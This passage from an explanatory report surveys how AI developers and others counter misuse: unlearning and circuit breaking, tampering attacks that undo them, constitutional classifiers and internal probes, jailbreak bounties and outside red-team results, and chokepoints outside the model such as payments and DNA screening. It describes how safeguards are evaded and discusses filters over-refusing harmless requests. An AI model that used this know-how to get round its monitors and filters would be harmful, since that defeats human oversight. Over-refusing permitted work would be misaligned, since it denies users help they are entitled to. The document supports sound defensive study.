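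Developers using refusal training have to anticipate how people will ask for harmful help. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breaking removes this need, because the processing behind a harmful answer is much the same whatever trick produced the answer. In their original tests on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, circuit breaking cut the average success rate across a range of attacks from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, and the model lost almost none of its general ability.

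### Why suppressed abilities come back

A model can stop showing an ability without losing it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates one reason with a very small model that has to represent many features in limited space. Suppose it represents features A and B as opposite directions along one line. Removing the line would remove both, so training that must preserve A tends to keep the line and suppress only the output for B. A small change might later restore that output. Something similar presumably happens in large models, where knowledge of dangerous viruses must overlap with knowledge of harmless ones.

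Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. If unlearning had removed those other facts, the retraining could not have restored them. But with all three unlearning methods, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses inflate that figure somewhat, but most of the knowledge had survived.

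The removed knowledge also comes back quickly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 and found that 16 steps of further training could undo even leading methods. Circuit breaking had the best balance of unlearning and general ability. It lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best attack through the prompt raised the score only to 28 per cent, but the best attack that changed the model itself raised it to 66. One other method held the score to 36 per cent against attacks of the second kind, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently.

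The 28 per cent figure matters as much as the 66 per cent because, on a closed service where most people can only type requests, hiding the knowledge may be nearly as good as removing it. That depends on the attacker, though. Deeb and Roger point out that manual attacks had got past RMU even though it resisted many automated ones.

Later work has mostly confirmed these findings. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar test of RMU and a newer method, CRISP, using paragraphs that did not contain the answers to the test questions. The models' recovery levelled off by the second pass through them. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model can even regain unlearned content by accident, when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data that doesn't include that content. A model that never learned the content does not acquire it this way, which fits what O'Brien's team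 found when it compared filtering with circuit breaking.

*K-Bench* (2026) criticises methods that change the weights for assuming that a question-and-answer test shows how much knowledge remains in the model. Methods that instead intervene while the model is running do less damage to general ability, but they may also hide the answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

Refusals are no harder to undo than unlearning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened with circuit breaking and similar defences. They could make every model largely comply with harmful requests while preserving at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This is why versions of open models that don't refuse are so common.

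Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences in 2026 withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but other researchers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, and many methods fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody knows how much the search for suitable training data would hinder an attacker.

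### Suppression during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggest that training for tamper resistance might work better if it ran for longer or took place during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested the pretraining idea in their November 2026 experiment with medical text.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content and removed the most medical fifth of the text. The most medical part of the removed text served as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one training step in the opposite direction on these examples, which made medical text harder for the model to predict. This is the simplest unlearning method. It tends to damage a finished model, but here it did little general damage, possibly because ordinary pretraining kept reinforcing everything else.

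For comparison, they trained models with document filtering alone, with document filtering followed by RMU, and with Rathi and Radford's token filtering. They fine-tuned every model on medical papers until it could predict unseen papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
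|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The twentyfold increase in retraining over filtering alone occurred only in the largest model. In the smallest, suppression tripled the retraining. RMU never increased it by more than about half. Suppression made the models somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, but in the largest model it harmed biology less than RMU or token filtering did.

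The growth with model size is the most encouraging result, because unlearning a finished model showed no such trend. But the amounts are tiny. Two million tokens is about twenty novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Every model caught up in the end, and the suppressed models' lead over token filtering on medical test questions had also disappeared by the end of the retraining. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether the trend would hold in much larger models or for truly dangerous subjects.

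A theoretical result from the month before is also relevant to how much any such method can guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model that lacks harmful information is not, for that reason alone, guaranteed to resist further training.

### Requests that reveal their purpose

Training a model to withhold help works best when the harm is plain from the conversation. If a user says whom they want to frighten and asks for a threatening message, the conversation already contains enough information to justify a refusal. So does a request for a sexual image of a named person, since refusing it doesn't require a guess about what the user will do with the image.

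The method works badly when a harmful project consists of parts that look innocent separately. Safe completions help if a single answer would reveal too much, but the graders score one answer at a time, and several acceptable answers can add up to something the developer would not have allowed. If the requests are in separate conversations, the model may be unable to connect them. Stricter training does not solve this, because a model that refused every innocent-looking part would also refuse the many people who ask for the same things for ordinary reasons.

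The fraudulent letter from a company director is also difficult because the request doesn't show who is asking. The company running the service may know more about the user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can now act on such knowledge, but something outside the model still has to identify those users.

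## The case for filtering requests and answers in use

The company that runs a closed model can put a classifier between the model and the user and block whatever the classifier flags. Advocates expect refusal training to fail sometimes and want a second check for when it does.

One argument for filtering is speed. A classifier is usually a separate program, so the company can replace it without retraining the model. OpenAI keeps a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks.

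In the most public example so far, blocking a jailbreak with a new filter took 19 days, including a government review, but this was still much faster than training a new model. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended the model for everybody. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the model came back on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts.

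Advocates also argue that a filter can target only a few severe harms. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, considered what a novice would need from a model to make a weapon capable of mass killing. The answers would have to be detailed, cover nearly every step, and be reliable, because a novice can't check them. The team therefore set out to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. By this reasoning, one leaked answer matters little. That is plausible for weapons, but not for a fraudulent letter or an abusive image, where a single output is all the user wanted.

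### From written rules to a classifier

The method begins with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category. The developers then vary these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and fine-tune other language models as classifiers to tell permitted from forbidden content. If a new danger appears, they edit the constitution and generate new examples. A classifier trained without the permitted list tends to block too much.

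An input classifier scores a request before the model answers it. An output classifier has to score the answer while the model is still writing it, because chat users expect to see the text as the model produces it. After every token, this classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

Some answers are hard to judge without the request that prompted them. A list of quantities and temperatures, for example, might be a recipe for bread or for something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But the new design used a larger model to check the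 answers, so it took 50 per cent more computation to run.

To reduce the compute needed, the team added a lighter classifier that checked all the traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the stronger one. The lighter classifier can flag too much, because a flag only leads to a second check, which the user never notices. But it has to catch nearly everything harmful, since traffic it doesn't flag gets no further check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement cut compute to less than a fifth of its earlier level.

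### Detectors on the model's internal signals

A first check can take even less computation if it reuses numbers that the model's layers have already computed. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful content. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

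The probe's training labels apply to whole conversations, but most harmful conversations start harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those openings low, and so teach it to flag innocent ones. The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

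On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get help with weapons, the probe did almost as well as a small separate classifier, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Anthropic's final system uses a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores for any exchange the probe flags as suspicious.

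In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet attacked their probes directly, and that a detector inside the model under attack might be easier to defeat. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues instead that an attacker can manipulate a model's answers much more easily than its internal signals. People have since attacked the complete system for many hours with little success, which is reassuring, but such a test can't show how much the probe contributed.

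OpenAI also uses detectors of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a service that pauses an answer on the user's screen when the model's internal signals look suspicious. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for biological, chemical and hacking topics. It sends the relevant conversations to a reasoning model, which compares each answer with a list of threats and blocks the riskiest answers.

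### Thousands of hours of attempts

For the first test of its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find faults. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody succeeded on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody succeeded on more than six. One report first looked like a success, but its author had benefited from a fault in the surrounding software, which is a good reason to test the whole system and not just the classifier.

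The prototype that passed this test also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real requests. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, against 14 per cent without them. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human effort went into testing the prototype, not this version. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, had produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

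The successor faced a similar test with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail, and as universal if it answered all eight. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
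| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the final design. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. The system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. For a hypothetical company that spends $100 million a year on running a model, the classifiers would cost about $1 million, down from almost $24 million.

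The usual comparison of refusals, from 0.38 per cent down to 0.05, makes the new design look better than it is. The older design in the table, with updated components and settings, already refused only 0.073 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came before the exchange classifier and the probe were added, and the clearest benefits of those two are lower cost and fewer weaknesses. The table also doesn't show which of the three newer designs is hardest to evade, because their rates come from two, five and one successful attacks, and luck could easily account for the order.

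"No universal jailbreak found" means that one group of people failed to meet a particular standard with the reward and time they were given. It's useful evidence about attackers with similar skill and patience, but it doesn't show that no such jailbreak exists. Testers in the bounty programme found none for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

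The standard also leaves out narrow attacks. Before Fable 5's release, a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. The US government still restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow and as giving no more help than other public models would.

A successful attack can leave the attacker with a worse model. Two attacks that got past the older classifiers reduced a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer would often be misled by a model with 32 per cent accuracy. But the loss of accuracy differed between the two attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues worried that somebody could find another that does less damage.

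### What outside testers found

A company that tests its own filters chooses the questions and the standard, so independent results carry more weight. Many come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that over several generations of models, the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

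Times vary widely around the average. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He attributed the progress to heavy investment in protecting against a limited set of requests, as one would expect if companies tune their filters to a few severe harms.

More recent results are less reassuring about the best-defended companies. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The team are full-time specialists, and most people would take far longer or give up, but any organised criminal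 group could obtain six hours of expert work.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field. For its July 2026 leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested flagship models from four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert, using 360 harmful requests in five fields. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. The other two models failed repeatedly, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search was $58 for one and $278 for the other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000 for the two models that withstood every attack, if such a jailbreak exists.

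FAR.AI says that defences already in use at some companies would close every gap it found, which is encouraging for filters as a technology. Relying on one company's filter is still risky, because a person whom one service turns away can try another.

According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. This is compatible with the leaderboard's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before the release and FAR.AI tested the released model. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider more expensive but particularly effective against strong defences. The $14,000 is therefore the price of one rather unsophisticated search method, and a better one might cost less.

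Stronger filters have also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent.

### Bans, reports and vetted users

A blocked request also gives the company information about the person who sent it. At OpenAI, an account that is flagged often enough goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, make the model more cautious with it, or stop giving it advanced help with biology and hacking. In more worrying cases, it suspends or bans the user. Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer's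 requests, so OpenAI can act against one abusive customer without cutting off the whole business.

A ban does not stop someone who is already planning an attack. Only the police can do that, and they may never hear of the plan unless the company tells them. The company's staff then have to judge from a conversation whether a person is dangerous or writing a thriller. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary reportedly stated that Anthropic had agreed to notify the government of malicious activity, but the newsletter does not define "malicious".

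Information about users can also justify giving some of them more help. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters broad. If they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service tells the user. This switch affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions but most requests about biology and chemistry, so it fell heavily on the scientists who would gain most from a stronger model. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

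Trusted access, which gives wider access to users the company has vetted, is supposed to make up for this. Anthropic offered approved cyber defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the filters on hacking. It also planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry filters, but not the hacking ones, for a small number of life scientists.

OpenAI has similar programmes for security work and biology, and vetting can greatly increase the help a user gets. In one test, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved demonstrating how a software flaw could be exploited, which security teams need to do to decide which flaws to fix first. With access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, it completed 92 per cent. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Because attackers have reason to steal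 trusted accounts, individual members must also turn on extra account security.

Vetting partly answers the complaint that early measures can't tell a criminal from a security team. A hospital's security department can prove what it is, although a fraudster and a company director still look alike. But vetting favours people who belong to a recognised institution. A talented student or an independent researcher may have an equally good reason for asking but much less evidence of it.

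### Harm spread over many harmless requests

No filter is likely to be perfect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that in some situations, no filter with a practical amount of computing power can separate harmful requests or answers from harmless ones. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. It also assumes that the filter cannot see inside the model, so it may not apply to detectors that use internal signals. But Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, also tested filters with access to the inside of the model. Using more computing power for filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers until it levelled off above zero.

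These results are about perfect protection, which hardly anyone promises. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It says it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can catch people before they use them widely.

A more practical objection to filters, which also applies to refusal training, is that a harmful project may consist entirely of requests that are harmless individually. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, and notes that the requests may come from several sessions or accounts. If an attacker's request is word for word what an honest student would ask, a filter that receives only that exchange must give both the same score. A better classifier can't fix this, because the exchange doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two people.

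Signs of misuse may appear in an account's history even when no single request is suspicious. Suppose there are six innocent questions, and one in ten of a service's biology users asks each one in a given year. If the questions were unrelated, only one user in a million would ask all six, so the combination would be worth reviewing. In practice the questions would be related, and a working virologist might ask them all. Monitoring accounts therefore works best alongside trusted access, which lets the virologist explain her work in advance.

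Account monitoring also makes it harder to search for a jailbreak. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness, without having their accounts closed. If a company banned each account after, say, 50 suspicious requests, the same search would use up almost 4,000 accounts. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries more about sustained help than about one bad answer, because it expects that an attacker would need to return repeatedly with laboratory problems.

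This reply is convincing for long projects by people who keep using the same account. It's weaker when the work is short, or when the company can't tell that several accounts belong to one person. It doesn't apply to a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

Filtering also requires the company to keep records of what people ask. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic on models of that class, including business customers' traffic, be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. A law firm or a hospital may still reasonably dislike having its confidential questions stored on another company's computers for a month because someone else might be building a weapon.

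## The case for acting outside the model

A classifier can't distinguish a fraudster from an honest user who types the same request. Those who favour acting outside the model think such cases are common enough that most of the effort should go into intervening at the email provider, the bank, the laboratory supplier or the target's own computers, where somebody can observe what the attacker does with the answer.

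### What the model does not know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Apart from the link or attachment, these are ordinary emails. One might remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open a file. Only the file is harmful, and the person who asks a model to write the email doesn't need to include it in the request. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

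They think the same is true of other harms. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns biological engineering in general. They also cite research on social media in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood could be useful to a propagandist. They conclude that the main defences belong in the places where attackers use a model's output, which they call attack surfaces. The best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of known harmful web addresses.

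*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that a model could judge a user's intentions better if it had extensive access to the user's personal information. But this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would create new ways for the information to leak. The essay also warns that restricting models can hurt defenders. If developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, the people who repair software lose a tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

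The essay calls refusal training extremely brittle and doubts that anyone can fix it, but the best safeguards of 2026 take far more effort to get past. This barely weakens the argument about emails, which doesn't depend on jailbreaks. AI agents weaken that argument more. In the essay's example, the attacker's own software combines several harmless-looking tasks, so the model never receives the whole plan. An agent that carries out most of an intrusion by itself receives much more of the plan. It may still be unable to check whether the network's owner has agreed to the test, but it has more information to judge by than a model asked for a single email.

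Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also less absolute than their title. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, and think a blanket refusal to generate nudes can be justified despite its drawbacks. They also see value in reviewing accounts after the fact. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to ruling out either kind of intervention and argues that the right stage depends on the case. Given Narayanan and Kapoor's concessions, the two sides seem to disagree mostly about how much to rely on each kind.

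### Adapting before an ability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach more generally. It distinguishes measures that change which AI abilities exist, or who can use them, from adaptation, which takes both as given and reduces the resulting harm. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt (avoidance), make the attempt less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy).

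Their example is a criminal who uses phishing to steal documents from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train its staff and let very few of them open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what he has bought. This scheme differs a little from Anderljung and Hazell's, which would count a chemical supplier turning away a suspicious customer as limiting capabilities rather than as helping society to adapt.

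Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to building for a warmer climate, which governments do alongside cutting emissions. They cite an estimate that climate adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. They expect controls on developers to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules for everyone who can train a model of a given ability will therefore cover more developers every year, including smaller ones.

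The policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help make a known virus, rapidly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Permanent controls on dangerous AI abilities would become similarly intrusive, and less and less effective.

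She instead proposes using the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open versions of new models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Her suggested preparations include helping power grid operators improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

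Toner doesn't promise that the buffers will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive together. If open models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as the Singapore statement estimates, a buffer may last less than a year, plus any warning from the forecasts. The statement also made societal resilience the fourth pillar of its research priorities.

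### What makes a chokepoint

Nearly everyone is outside the model, but most people can do little to prevent the harm. In the invoice fraud, the employee who receives the letter could telephone the director, but protecting a whole country this way would mean changing the habits of millions of employees. A few large email providers could do more if the letter didn't look like ordinary business. The bank is better placed because the fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money, the number of banks is limited, and a large first payment to a newly opened account is at least a little suspicious.

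The comparison suggests four conditions for a useful chokepoint. Attackers must need it, or blocking it will only inconvenience them. Few enough parties should control it that someone can persuade or compel them all to act. Those parties must be able to recognise misuse, or they will turn away honest customers, as an overcautious model does. Finally, it must be slow or expensive for a blocked attacker to get a substitute. This last condition is easy to overlook, because a step that very few parties control today can still take only five minutes to replace.

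### From a spam message to a bank

A study of spam established this way of thinking. Most anti-spam work at the time went into filtering messages. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) instead traced everything a seller needed to turn a message into money, and asked which part would be hardest to replace.

From August to October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam. Their software visited sites covering over 98 per cent of those links and grouped pages with similar content. The researchers focused on medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The sites for these goods used 69,002 registered web addresses but belonged to only 45 sales programmes. Each programme supplied the shops and handled the orders for many independent advertisers.

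The websites didn't show which bank received a customer's money, so the team attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, choosing goods it could legally buy. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and the card issuer could then identify the bank that received each payment. The 76 payments went to just 13 banks. The table compares the banks with the sellers' other needs.

| What the seller needed | How concentrated the supply was | How hard it was to replace |
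|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had almost 40% of the addresses, but about 900 others could sell them | Often under $1 |
| Web hosting | One company had over 10% of the web servers, among thousands of providers | Cheap and available on demand |
| Physical goods | 13 suppliers, with no clear bottleneck | Not measured, but other suppliers were probably plentiful |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | At least five days and often weeks, plus fees |

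The 95 per cent is a share of advertising, because the team had no sales figures. The team also assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank, and its purchases supported this with two small exceptions.

Concentration alone would have made registrars look promising too. What sets the banks apart is the cost of losing one. Levchenko and colleagues measure an intervention's effect on a seller as the cost of a replacement plus the income lost while arranging it:

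effect on the seller = replacement cost + income lost in the meantime

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shop sells $10,000 of goods a day. If it loses its web address and needs an hour to set up another, it loses about $420 in sales and pays a dollar for the new address. If it loses its bank and needs a week to replace it, it loses $70,000 in sales. It may also lose money it has already earned, because banks commonly withhold a tenth of a risky merchant's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With a 90-day hold, that would put another $90,000 at risk.

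The team went on placing orders for four months after the study, and many programmes changed banks. Three large medicine programmes moved to a bank the team had not seen before, but all the others that switched went to banks on the original list. This is good evidence that few banks would take such customers. The team proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments to the banks involved. A few undercover purchases could update the list of banks faster than a seller could open a new account. American card issuers had already blocked some payments to gambling sites, though the team expected the proposal to be politically difficult.

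### What happened when payments stopped

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began to make test purchases and complain to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for medicines and software over two years, placed 429 successful orders, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in the complaint went out of use within 30 days.

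Sellers often kept trading after their accounts closed. Of 48 accounts that closed after a complaint, 33 belonged to programmes whose next successful sale went through a different bank, and 10 (21 per cent) belonged to programmes from which the team could never buy again. That is hardly more than the 18 per cent for accounts that closed without a complaint. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers turned away people they suspected of investigating them.

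The averages combine two trades with very different results. In software, 38 per cent of accounts (6 of 16) had no further sales after a complaint, against 18 per cent of those without one. In medicines, the share was lower after a complaint, at 13 per cent against 18. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages fit the same pattern. One member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. An advertiser for the pharmacies complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but most pharmacies stayed open, with more failed orders and riskier banking.

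McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the difference to persistence. One large software company had complained about every programme, and then about every replacement account, so no bank could expect to make money from these customers. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and that trade was bigger and more profitable. The scarcity of banks gave complainants an opportunity, but they had to keep complaining to use it. A test purchase cost only a few tens of dollars, while a seller forced to change banks could lose more than $1 million in withheld income. Complaints were also well targeted, because each began with proof that the shop was selling the goods.

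In a later case, customers paid a service called vDOS to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. Researchers posed as customers of about a dozen such services to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal seized the accounts and the money in them. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that vDOS's monthly income fell from a peak of over $42,000 in the month before this effort began to just over $20,000 in the service's last full month.

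A fall in one company's income could have other causes, but a leaked copy of the vDOS database supports the explanation that losing regulated payment services reduced its income. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) found that customers who had paid through those services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Still, vDOS kept roughly half its income until somebody hacked it and the authorities arrested its operators.

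All of these sellers wanted money from large numbers of ordinary customers. Payment firms may be able to put similar pressure on companies that sell fake nudes. But terrorists and people who lie to voters for political reasons have no customers, so a chokepoint for them has to be something they buy or use.

### Checking orders and repairing software

The purchase of synthetic DNA is the leading candidate for a place to intervene outside the model against biological weapons. In June 2026, heads of AI laboratories wrote to the US Congress asking it to make synthesis screening mandatory. The request is somewhat convenient for them, since the duty would fall on another industry. It is still sensible if attackers need to order DNA and the checks catch dangerous orders, because screening then works whichever model the customer used, if any.

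Screening tries to stop the wrong people from getting what they need but leaves the target as vulnerable as before, whereas hardening makes the target more difficult to damage, whoever attacks it. A company that repairs a flaw in its software doesn't have to decide which of its visitors are criminals, so it avoids false alarms almost entirely. But no small group of firms can do the work for everyone, because the software's maintainers have to write the repair and then each hospital, school or business that runs the software has to install it.

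Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, think history supports hardening the systems that attackers target. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. The response was to improve browsers and operating systems, pay people to report flaws, and install fixes more reliably, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that found flaws on a scale no person could match were free to download for years and came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence again. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

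AI speeds up the search for flaws, but attackers can exploit a flaw until it is repaired. Kapoor and Narayanan call existing efforts, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted testing extended to hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for reporting flaws extended beyond technology companies' products. Both measures would uncover more flaws for maintainers to repair, so an adaptation buffer used mostly to find flaws would be partly wasted.

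### Finished harms and slow defences

Acting outside the model can do little when the output itself is the harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor exempt sexual images of children from their argument. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports the view that developers can stop such outputs most efficiently while building the model. It describes many criticisms of relying on models as compelling, but doesn't try to settle the dispute.

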